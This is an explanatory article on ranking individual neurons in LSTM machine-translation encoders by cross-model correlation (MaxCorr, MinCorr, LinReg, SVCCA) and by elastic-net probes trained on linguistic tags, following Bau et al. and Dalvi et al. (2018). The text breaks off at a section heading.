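# Neuron ranking and cross-model correlation in LSTM machine translation encoders

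## LSTM translation models and the question of single neurons

A neural machine translation system computes a list of several hundred numbers for each word of the source sentence and composes the translation from these lists. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron. In 2018, six researchers at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) asked whether single neurons matter to the translation, and whether a person can work out what any of them responds to. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons by comparing separately trained translation models. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) added a method that starts from words with grammatical labels.

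Both papers study the long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that is now a historical design for translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) that generative language models were the predominant approach in the 2025 round of WMT, the field's yearly comparison of systems.

### Encoder, decoder and attention

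A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. At word $t$, it combines a numerical representation of the word, $x_t$, with its state after the previous word, $h_{t-1}$, to get a new state $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. The state is a vector that holds what the network has retained of the sentence so far.

Early neural translation systems joined two such networks. The encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector. The decoder then produced the translation word by word, using that vector and the words it had already produced. Training adjusted both networks together on pairs of sentences to maximize the probability of the correct translation.

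One vector is very little room for a long sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one encoder vector per source word instead, and let the decoder take a fresh weighted average of them before each word of the translation. This is attention. For the $i$-th word of the translation the decoder receives

$$v_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

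Here $e_{ij}$ is a score for how well source word $j$ matches the point the decoder has reached. A small network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computes it from the decoder's previous state and $h_j$. The exponentials make all the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. If the decoder is about to produce the French for "supported" and puts a weight of 0.9 on that word, then $v_i$ is mostly the encoder's vector for "supported". Bahdanau and colleagues also ran the encoder over the sentence in both directions and concatenated the two states for each word, so that each word's vector reflects the words before and after it.

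Each number in $v_i$ is a weighted average of the numbers at the same position in the source vectors. Setting the 40th number to zero for every source word therefore also sets it to zero in everything that reaches the decoder through attention, though the weights may shift a little because the scores depend on the same vectors. This makes it easy to change one neuron and see how the translation changes.

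### What an LSTM computes

Bahdanau and colleagues used a simpler recurrent unit. The MIT and QCRI models used LSTMs, which keep a second vector, the cell $c_t$, as a memory. Three gates control it. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at every word from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new material $\tilde{c}_t$ that the current word offers, and the output gate $o_t$ determines how much of the result the rest of the network receives:

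$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a cell can gather information over many words while its output gate stays near 0, without affecting the rest of the network, and then suddenly affect it when the gate opens.

The second equation also limits $h_t$. The function $\tanh$ maps every number to one strictly between −1 and 1, and the output gate can only shrink the result, so every number the encoder passes to the decoder lies in that range. For example, a cell entry of 3 gives $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$, which a gate of 0.6 reduces to about 0.6. A cell entry of 300 with the gate fully open still gives no more than 1. The limit matters when researchers set a neuron's value themselves, because they can choose a value, such as 10, that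 the encoder could never have produced.

### Neurons, activations and correlation

Dalvi and colleagues define a neuron as one dimension of the representation, such as the 232nd entry of $h_t$ across all words. Its activation is its value on a particular word in a particular sentence. The same word can give different activations in different sentences because $h_t$ also depends on the context.

The two papers study different numbers of neurons. Bau and colleagues used only the top layer of a two-layer encoder, which gave them 500 neurons. Dalvi and colleagues used two bidirectional layers with 500-dimensional states, and in their paper 50 neurons make up 2.5% of the total, which implies about 2,000 neurons. The "top 50" is therefore 10% of the neurons in the first paper but only 2.5% in the second, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing their results.

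To compare a neuron in one model with a neuron in another, both papers use the Pearson correlation. Give both models the same words, write down the two activations for each word, and compute

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages. The result runs from −1 to 1. Here is an invented case with four words:

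| Word | Neuron in model A | Neuron in model B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| committee | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| supports | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| efforts | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The averages are 0.4 and 0. Subtracting them leaves −0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1 for the first neuron and the original values for the second. The products of these pairs sum to −0.40, the squares sum to 0.36 and 0.50, and so $\rho = -0.40/\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.50} \approx -0.94$. Both neurons single out the verb, the first with a high activation and the second with a low one. They still count as a match despite the minus sign, because whether a network marks verbs with high or low values is an accident of training. Halving all of the second neuron's activations would leave $\rho$ unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale.

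A correlation this strong can arise by chance over four words, so the researchers compute it over whole evaluation sets. Even a strong correlation does not show what the two neurons respond to, which could be verbs or the third word of a sentence.

### BLEU

Testing whether a neuron matters to a translation model also requires a measure of translation quality. Both papers use BLEU, which compares the machine's output with a human reference translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 to 100.

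BLEU scores a translation by how closely its wording matches a reference, so a good translation can score badly. Suppose the reference is "Le Comité a soutenu les efforts" and the system produces "Le Comité a appuyé les efforts", using a synonym for "supported". Five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs and one of the four triples. But every sequence of four words contains the synonym, so none of those match, and the geometric mean of the four match rates is zero. Researchers avoid this by pooling the counts over a whole test set, where BLEU is more useful, though a small change in the score is still hard to interpret.

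Bahdanau and colleagues trained English-French systems on sentences of up to 50 words and measured 17.82 BLEU without attention and 26.75 with it. An established phrase-based system, which used no end-to-end neural network, scored 33.30 on the same test. Attention added about nine points, so a loss of 15 or 20 points ruins a translation system.

### Localised or distributed?

By 2018 there was good evidence that translation models learn grammar from example translations alone. Researchers usually showed this with a probe, a classifier that works on the model's activations. They ran the trained translation model on some sentences, stored the activation vector for each word, and trained the classifier to predict a label such as "noun" or "past tense" from the vector. If the classifier does well on words it has not seen, the vectors must contain information about the label. MIT News' *Putting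 neural networks under the microscope* describes earlier work of this kind by the same researchers, in which the lower layers of a network helped to classify simpler features, such as the structure of a word, and the higher layers helped with features closer to meaning.

Such a probe doesn't show how the information is arranged in the vector. Tense might be localised in one neuron that is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, or distributed across a few hundred neurons that each respond so slightly to the difference that no single one is of much use. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a later survey by three of the six researchers, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish analysis of whole representations, which examines what knowledge they contain, from analysis of neurons, which examines how that knowledge is structured. They also ask how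 redundantly a network stores what it has learned. Redundancy complicates the analysis because removing one of five neurons that all carry tense may do no harm, even though that neuron carries tense perfectly well.

The accuracy of a classifier on the whole vector cannot distinguish the localised case from the distributed one. For example, a model might have two neurons, one at 0.6 for present tense and −0.6 for past, and the other noise. A classifier then only needs to check the sign of the first. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees leaves each neuron with a weaker tense signal, about 0.42 in size, mixed with some of the noise. The noise enters the two neurons with opposite signs, so a classifier that adds them together cancels it and is exactly as accurate as before. The same holds in 500 dimensions. A linear classifier scores a vector $h$ by a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, and $(Rw) \cdot (Rh)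 = w \cdot h$ for any rotation $R$, so rotation does not change the best achievable accuracy. It does change the weights, and Dalvi and colleagues' labelled method makes use of this.

The design of the LSTM gives some reason to think that single neurons are meaningful. Its gates multiply entry by entry, so each dimension has its own memory and gates, and the dimensions are not arbitrary axes as they would be if the network only multiplied by matrices. But the LSTM also multiplies by matrices before and after the gates, and these can mix the dimensions freely, so an experiment is needed to find out whether single neurons are meaningful.

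Bau and colleagues' second objection to probes was that they need labels. Somebody has to annotate a body of text or run an automatic tagger over it, and the analysis can find only what the annotation scheme covers. If a translation model relies heavily on a pattern that linguists have no tag for, a probe for parts of speech will miss it.

Earlier work had already reported single neurons with a clear role. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained character-level LSTMs, including one on the Linux kernel source code and one on *War and Peace*. They found a cell that in effect counts line length, starting high and decaying until the next line break, and others that switch on inside quotation marks or comments. Some of the quotation cells kept track of a quotation for well over 100 characters, although training could not directly pick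 up dependencies of that length.

These striking findings came from visual inspection, which, as Sajjad and colleagues note, is subjective and can't be done for every neuron in a network. Inspection also doesn't show whether the network would perform worse without the cell. Computer vision researchers were debating this question in 2018. Bau and colleagues cite one study that cast doubt on the importance of individual units, and another that masked units and found that they contribute to recognising specific classes of object.

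### The two papers

The same six researchers wrote both papers, though their names appear in a different order. Anthony Bau (then an undergraduate), Yonatan Belinkov (a postdoctoral researcher) and James Glass (a senior research scientist) were at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Hassan Sajjad, Nadir Durrani and Fahim Dalvi were at QCRI, which is part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University. Bau and colleagues' paper appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and Dalvi and colleagues' paper appeared at that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

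Bau and colleagues wanted to know how much individual neurons matter to translation quality, whether they contain linguistic information that a person can interpret, and whether changing them gives control over the output. They set out to rank neurons without labels. They started from a hypothesis in research on vision networks that separately trained models learn similar properties and so end up with similar important neurons. If that is right, a neuron with close counterparts in other models is more likely to matter.

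The paper by Dalvi and colleagues focuses more on linguistics. One of its two ranking methods is a version of the cross-model comparison, and the other trains a classifier on labelled words and ranks neurons by the classifier's weights. The researchers used both rankings to ask which properties are localised and which are distributed, and whether some neurons serve only one property. They also studied language models, which predict the next word of a text, to see if information is more spread out there than in translation models. Finally, they asked how much the neurons found through labels matter to the model's actual task. This is perhaps the most important of the four questions, because a classifier can make good use of a neuron that the translation model hardly needs.

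Part of the motivation was practical. Turkish has a pronoun that covers both "he" and "she", and Bau and colleagues give examples in which Google Translate rendered it as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. If a few identifiable neurons encoded gender, researchers could perhaps correct the bias by adjusting them, without training a new model. Belinkov told MIT News that the aim was a finer-grained understanding of these networks and "better control of how these models behave". Dalvi and colleagues were also interested in making models smaller, since a reliable ranking would help identify which neurons can be removed.

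## Ranking neurons by comparing independently trained models

Researchers rank neurons without labels by running the same text through several separately trained models and scoring each neuron in one model by how strongly its activations correlate with those of neurons in the others. Bau and colleagues took the idea from work on image recognition.

### Matching neurons in image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks to classify photographs. The networks closely followed the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and differed only in their random initial weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers wanted to find out whether networks that perform so similarly learn the same features or different ones.

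The 40th neuron of one network has no special relation to the 40th neuron of another, because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Li and colleagues therefore paired neurons in the same layer of different networks by the correlation of their activations over the whole validation set. They call it a semi-matching when each neuron is paired with the neuron in the other network that correlates best with it, even if several neurons share a partner. In a matching, each neuron has its own partner, and an algorithm chooses the pairs to maximize total correlation.

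In the first layer, semi-matching produced correlations from almost 1 for the best-matched neurons down to about 0.3 for the worst. Deeper layers matched less well. The share of neurons with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The researchers repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, and got much the same result.

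When the two kinds of pairing disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest this might happen when, for example, one network uses six filters for human faces and the other uses five. Five of the six filters then get good partners, and the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter.

A neuron with no single counterpart in another network may still be predictable from a group of neurons there. To test this, the researchers trained a linear map from a layer of one network to the same layer of another, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a reasonable prediction of each neuron in the other network's first layer, and an average of 2.5 did in the second. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that small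 groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspaces, but that the individual neurons, which are the basis vectors, differ. For example, one network might have a neuron for an edge's brightness and another for its angle, while a second network has two neurons that each respond to a mixture of both.

Li and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for a method that ranks single neurons. It can find features that many networks each represent in one neuron, but it will tend to miss features that networks represent in a shared subspace along different axes. Li and colleagues also left open how removing the poorly matched filters would affect performance. Bau and colleagues ran roughly that experiment on translation models.

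### The translation models

The two translation papers compare different collections of models:

| | Bau and colleagues | Dalvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Translation directions | English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, plus English into English | English into French, French into English, German into English |
| Models per direction | 3 | 3 |
| Training text per model | 500,000 sentences | One third of the corpus, or about 670,000 sentences for English and French |
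| Encoder | Two layers, of which they rank the top one | Two bidirectional layers |
| Neurons in the ranking | 500 | About 2,000 |
| Correlation | Absolute value | Signed |

Bau and colleagues trained all 18 models on the United Nations parallel corpus, a collection of UN documents in several languages, and computed the correlations on its official test set. They trained the three models for each target language on separate parts of the training data. The English-to-English models are auto-encoders, which learn only to reproduce their input. They are a useful contrast because a feature that helps with translation but not with copying should be weaker in them.

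All 18 encoders take English input, so models with different target languages can be compared. Correlations are calculated from two neurons' activations on the same words, so an encoder for German can't be compared this way with one for English. But Dalvi and colleagues compared only models for the same task, with identical settings but different training data and starting weights. They used UN text for English and French, and IWSLT translation campaign data for German. They also trained language models on the source side of the same data and ranked their neurons the same way.

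In Bau and colleagues' character-based models, a small convolutional network builds a vector for each word from its letters, which the LSTM takes as input. Many translation systems of the time instead split rare words into fragments, which would have given several activations for one word. Bau and colleagues used whole words to make the neurons easier to interpret. Building the vectors from letters also gives the encoder direct access to spelling, so a neuron can detect an ending such as "-ed" without having learned each verb separately.

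### MaxCorr and MinCorr

Write $x_i^m$ for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the test words, and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation. Bau and colleagues define the maximum correlation, MaxCorr, as

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

MaxCorr scores a neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in any other model. With 18 models of 500 neurons each, there are 17 × 500 = 8,500 candidates. One strong match is enough for a high score, so MaxCorr assumes only that an important feature is captured by a single neuron in each of at least two models.

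The minimum correlation, MinCorr, is stricter:

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \; \max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

The inner maximum finds the neuron's best match in each other model, and the outer minimum keeps the weakest of these matches. A neuron scores well only if every other model has a single neuron that behaves like it.

The two can disagree, as an invented example shows. Models A, B and C each have a few neurons, and the table gives the correlations of two neurons in A with those in B and C.

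| | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A1's strongest correlation is 0.95 with a neuron in model B and 0.40 with one in model C. A2's strongest correlations are 0.80 in B, ignoring the sign, and 0.75 in C. MaxCorr takes the larger number for each neuron and ranks A1 first, at 0.95 against 0.80. MinCorr takes the smaller number and ranks A2 first, at 0.75 against 0.40. If A1 responds to something that C spreads over several neurons or never learned, MinCorr ranks A1 lower as a result, while MaxCorr does not.

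The real rankings also disagree. In one English-Spanish model, neurons 464 and 342 rank first and second by MaxCorr and swap places under MinCorr. The difference is much larger for neuron 166 of an English-Arabic model, which ranks 6th by MaxCorr and 119th by MinCorr.

### LinReg

Both of these scores require a single neuron on each side. Bau and colleagues' regression ranking, LinReg, requires one only in the model whose neurons are being ranked. It predicts a neuron's activation on each word $t$ from all the neurons of another model, and uses the mean squared error of the best linear prediction:

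$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(x_{i,t}^m - w \cdot x_t^{m'} - b\right)^2$$

Here $x_t^{m'}$ is the vector of all of the other model's activations on word $t$, $w$ and $b$ are the regression weights and constant, and $T$ is the number of words. Neurons with a small error rank highest. This kind of measure can detect when one model localises a piece of information that another distributes. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by Wu and five of the six researchers behind the translation papers, describes this situation.

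Regression on all the neurons in the other model can always do at least as well as regression on the best single one, so a neuron with a close match there will also be predictable. But a neuron can be predictable without having a close match, so LinReg can give high scores to neurons that would score low in a comparison of single neurons. Unlike Li and colleagues' sparse maps, LinReg has no penalty limiting how many neurons contribute to the prediction.

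Ranking neurons by raw mean squared error favors those with low variance, because the error equals the neuron's variance multiplied by the share of that variance the regression fails to explain. For example, if a neuron has a variance of 0.25 and the regression explains 90% of it, the error is 0.025. If another neuron has a variance of 0.01 and the regression explains none of it, the error is only 0.01, so the second neuron ranks higher. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before the regression removes this problem.

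### SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds directions that two models share, where a direction is a weighted sum of neurons, instead of using single neurons from either model. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to compare layers of image networks.

The method has two steps. The researchers first find the directions in which each model's activations vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. Bau and colleagues used principal component analysis for this. Then canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weights $a$ in one model and $b$ in the other that give the most strongly correlated pair of directions:

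$$\max_{a,\,b} \; \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{XX}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{YY}\, b}}$$

The matrices $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ hold the covariances within each model, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between the models. The fraction is the Pearson correlation of the two weighted sums. After finding the most correlated pair of sums, CCA finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Bau and colleagues rank the directions by these correlations, one pair of models at a time.

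The first step matters because CCA gives small fluctuations the same weight as large ones. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer with 50 dimensions and another with 200, of which 50 match the smaller layer perfectly. CCA gives the same correlations whether the other 150 are noise or useful information. Discarding the low-variance directions first helps distinguish the two cases.

Raghu and colleagues also had evidence that directions can be a better unit than individual neurons. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and found that restricting a layer of 512 neurons to its top 25 SVCCA directions barely reduced accuracy. When they kept whole neurons, chosen at random or by highest activation, they needed far more than 25 to do as well. Keeping 100 neurons chosen for their importance to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping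 those 20 directions, which suggests that each direction is spread across five or more neurons on average.

For the English-Spanish model, Bau and colleagues list the top 20 neurons in each of the three rankings. MaxCorr and MinCorr share seven neurons, MaxCorr and LinReg eight, and MinCorr and LinReg twelve. Two random sets of 20 neurons from 500 would share about one on average. Seven neurons are on all three lists, but the rankings otherwise differ considerably.

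### Choosing the models

Which neurons rank highly in a cross-model comparison depends on how the models differ. Li and colleagues varied only the random starting weights and trained every network on the same images, so an oddity of the training set could have produced the same neuron in each of them. The models in both translation papers were trained on separate data, which makes this less likely. Varying the target language also lowers the rank of neurons that are useful for only one language.

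MinCorr is particularly sensitive to whether the auto-encoders count among the other models. Bau and colleagues list the best counterpart in each of the 17 other models for an English-Arabic neuron that follows verb tense. For each of the five target languages, at least one model has a counterpart with an absolute correlation of 0.5 or above, and the highest is 0.69, in a French model. But the best match in one auto-encoder, which doesn't translate, is only 0.03. If the auto-encoders are counted, the neuron's MinCorr score is therefore 0.03, while its MaxCorr score is 0.69.

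Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by comparing a model's final state with checkpoints saved earlier in the same training run, which requires no extra training. This ranking shared 34 of its top 50 neurons with the ranking across models for English-Spanish, and 33 for English-Arabic, where chance would give five. The agreement is a little surprising because checkpoints from one run are not independent. Each neuron develops from the neuron at the same position in an earlier checkpoint, so one that stopped changing early will match its earlier versions even if no other model has a similar neuron. Perhaps the features that models learn early and keep are also the ones that different models share.

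Dalvi and colleagues also tried ranking neurons within a single trained model, which takes even less compute, by their variance and by their distance from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons matched those in the cross-model ranking, so comparing models does more than pick out the neurons that vary most.

Comparing different architectures is harder. Wu and colleagues applied the same kinds of scores to ELMo, BERT, GPT and XLNet, four families of language models that represent each word based on its context. The original ELMo is recurrent, and the other three are Transformers, which are attention-based. Similarity between whole layers was fairly high across families, but matches between single neurons were weak. The regression score found the most similarity between models, which suggests that a neuron in one family often corresponds to a combination of neurons in another. The families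 also had different training data, which may account for part of the difference. Still, ranking neurons by single matches seems to work best when all the models have the same design.

### The sign of the correlation

Dalvi and colleagues' score is MaxCorr without the absolute value, so only a positive correlation counts as a match. This is hard to justify for an LSTM. If the weights and bias that produce a neuron's new cell content $\tilde{c}_t$ change sign, so do its cell $c_t$ and output $h_t$, since $\tanh(-c) = -\tanh(c)$. If every weight that takes this neuron as input also changes sign, the model produces exactly the same translations, but the neuron's correlation with every neuron in other models changes sign.

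Li and colleagues also used signed correlations, but their networks set negative activations to zero, so flipping a neuron's sign would change what the network computes.

In Bau and colleagues' results, 12 of the tense neuron's 17 best counterparts have a negative correlation with it. The signed score would still be 0.66 instead of 0.69, because with that many models there is also a strong positive match. Dalvi and colleagues compare each neuron with only two other models. If the signs are random, a neuron with one good counterpart in each model has a one in four chance that both correlations are negative. The signed score would then count neither match, and the neuron could rank lower than it should. This doesn't invalidate the neurons at the top of Dalvi and colleagues' ranking, but some equally well-matched ones are probably missing from it.

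### One-to-one matching

Both translation papers let several neurons share the same counterpart, as in Li and colleagues' semi-matching. This suits a ranking because if one model has six neurons for a feature and another has five, all six can score well, whereas one-to-one matching would give one of them a poor partner and a low rank. But high scores throughout a model don't show that another model has the same set of neurons, since a hundred neurons could all get their high scores from the same counterpart.

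One-to-one matching is still useful for aligning separately trained networks before averaging their weights. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses Li and colleagues' method to put the neurons of two networks in the same order, with 1 minus the correlation as the distance between each pair. Without this step, averaging mixes unrelated neurons and can produce a network that performs badly.

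A strict one-to-one matching also requires layers of equal size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting each neuron split its match among several neurons in the other network. The match weights must add up to the same total for every neuron within a layer, so the neurons in the larger network cannot all match the same neuron, whereas under MaxCorr they can. When the layers are the same size, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one matching.

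### Neurons or directions

Suppose two models both encode tense and number as independent signals of equal strength. Model A gives each signal its own neuron, while in model B one neuron carries the sum of the two signals and the other carries their difference. A's tense neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with either neuron in B. If B mixes four signals equally over four neurons, the best correlation falls to 0.5, and with ten signals over ten neurons it is about 0.32. MaxCorr and MinCorr rank the tense neuron lower as B mixes more signals, although B always contains the same information as A. LinReg predicts the neuron perfectly in every case, and SVCCA finds a perfectly correlated pair of directions.

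This makes SVCCA safer for finding out whether two models contain the same information. But it can't show whether either model keeps tense in one neuron, because rotating all the activations wouldn't change its result. Khosla and Williams similarly object that rotation-invariant measures in general miss some of the structure that neuron matching captures. Recent work often uses both kinds of measure. For example, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) includes soft matching alongside the best rotation between two networks and linear prediction of one from the other.

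Bau and colleagues' four rankings can be read the same way. A neuron that ranks high by LinReg but low by MaxCorr probably carries information that other models distribute across several neurons. A neuron that ranks high by both has a close counterpart in at least one other model, which is better evidence that training tends to put that feature in a single neuron.

### High scores without a shared feature

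The largest of many correlations is likely to be high even if none of them means much. This is mainly because the neurons all respond to the same sentences, and much of their variation may come from a small number of common signals. Random noise would have little effect, since over a test set of 100,000 words, the highest of 8,500 correlations with pure noise would be below 0.02.

If every neuron in every model were a random mixture of the same 20 independent signals, no neuron would represent anything in particular, and two neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.22, positive or negative. Yet a neuron's best match among 8,500 candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.75, so a MaxCorr score that high would be expected even if the models shared only a subspace. The score also depends on the number of candidates, so values from Bau and colleagues' 8,500 candidates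 are not directly comparable with those from the roughly 4,000 in Dalvi and colleagues' study.

The tense neuron's best match among the 500 neurons of an auto-encoder is only 0.03, so the effect can't be this strong for every neuron. A bias that raised all scores equally also wouldn't change the ranking, which depends only on their order. Neurons that vary mainly with a few strong, common signals do distort it, because they are more likely to closely match neurons in other models than neurons with a specialised role are.

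Word position is the obvious example because it has the same value for every model that reads a given sentence, and a recurrent network can easily track it as its state updates word by word. Many of the neurons at the top of the MinCorr list do track position. They may well be important for translation, but their high scores are weak evidence of this, because such a simple signal would probably appear in many models even if they relied on it little.

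A shared design can make models resemble each other even before training. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights and found that models of the same family were more similar to each other than to models of the other family. Their similarity measure compared whole layers, so the result does not directly concern single neurons.

Neither translation paper includes a baseline that would distinguish these cases. Comparing a trained model with untrained ones would show how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input. Randomly mixing the other model's neurons before looking for the best match, as later researchers did, would show how much comes from a shared subspace. Without these baselines, a correlation of 0.7 could reflect a feature that each model encodes in a single neuron, or it could be the highest of several thousand chance correlations.

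The rankings also put a neuron at the bottom if it has no counterpart in any other model, even when it matters a great deal to its own, and no baseline can fix this. Li and colleagues found many neurons without counterparts when they compared image networks. Both translation papers test whether such neurons matter less than shared ones by erasing neurons from the top and bottom of the ranking and measuring the loss in BLEU.

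## Ranking neurons with labelled linguistic data

To find neurons that carry a named property, such as tense or number, the same researchers trained a probe, here a linear classifier, on labelled words and ranked the neurons by the size of the classifier's weights. This method, which they call linguistic correlation analysis, needs only one translation model. Comparing models can show that a neuron recurs from one training run to the next, but not which property it carries.

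### The labelled words

Dalvi and colleagues ran the encoder on tagged sentences and stored each word's roughly 2,000 activations with its tag. They used three kinds of tag. Part-of-speech tags mark classes such as nouns and past-tense verbs. Morphological tags make finer distinctions, such as between the third person singular and plural of the future tense. Semantic tags mark what kind of thing a word refers to, such as a location or a month.

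For the first two kinds, they trained the classifier on 20,000 sentences chosen at random from the translation models' training text and tested it on 4,000 sentences from the official test sets. Standard taggers supplied the labels: TreeTagger for French parts of speech, LoPar for German and MXPOST for English. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce a tagger's output, including its mistakes. The semantic tags came from an existing annotated collection, which covers only English, with 42,000 sentences for training and 12,000 for testing.

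The group released its code as an open toolkit. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) describes it. The toolkit extracts activations from a trained model and ranks the neurons, either by comparing models or by using labels. Users can look up the words that activate a neuron most, erase the neuron, or set its value by hand. NeuroX still offers linguistic correlation analysis, now for Transformer models. Its source code also settles some details the paper leaves open.

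### The classifier and its two penalties

The classifier is a logistic regression. For a word $x_i$ with activations $z_i$, the probability of label $l$ is

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

where $\theta_l$ holds one weight per neuron for that label. Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

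The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability. The other two penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, and the sum of their squares, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$.

Penalties rule out weights that make a neuron look important without affecting the predictions. Without a penalty, adding 3 to one neuron's weight for every label would change all of a word's scores by the same amount. The softmax division would cancel the change, so the probabilities would stay the same while the neuron appeared far more important.

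The L1 penalty increases by $\lambda_1$ for each unit of weight, even when the weight is small. Weights that don't improve the predictions enough to offset this penalty shrink to almost zero. The L2 penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it reduces large weights strongly and barely affects small ones. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the best predictions require a combined weight of 2. The sum of absolute weights, which L1 penalizes, is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two share it equally. The sum of squared weights, which L2 penalizes, is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if they share it equally. L2 therefore spreads weight over correlated neurons, while L1 alone may rank one near the top and the other near the bottom.

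The elastic net combines both penalties. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, reported that it keeps the sparsity of L1 and that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected an encoder to contain both specialised neurons and groups of neurons that jointly carry a property.

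The choice of penalty changes the ranking considerably. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) ranked neurons in BERT for individual parts of speech. The top neurons under the elastic net and under L1 alone overlapped by up to 64%, but those under L2 alone overlapped by at most 29% with those from any other method.

### Choosing the strength of the penalties

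Dalvi and colleagues tried 81 combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on English part-of-speech tags. These are the accuracies, in percent, with only one of the penalties switched on:

| Strength | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 94.0 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| L2 only | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 80.5 | 14.3 |

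At 14.3% accuracy, the penalties have presumably shrunk all the weights to nearly zero, so the classifier gives every word the same common tag. The researchers wanted as much selection among neurons as possible without losing accuracy. They chose $10^{-5}$ for both penalties, which gives 93.4% accuracy, and used these values for every language, tag set and model.

The L2 penalty probably does little at this strength. With $\lambda_1$ at $10^{-5}$, raising $\lambda_2$ from 0 to $10^{-5}$ changes the accuracy from 93.41% to 93.40%. NeuroX's code also uses the square root of the sum of squares instead of the sum. In that form, the L2 penalty never pushes a weight toward zero harder than an L1 penalty of equal strength. If the published experiments used the same code, their rankings are probably close to what L1 alone would give.

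The code also averages the prediction error over each batch of words, whereas the printed formula sums it over all words. A penalty of $10^{-5}$ would be negligible next to a sum over 20,000 sentences, but not next to an average. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formula would therefore need to search for new penalty values.

### From weights to a ranking

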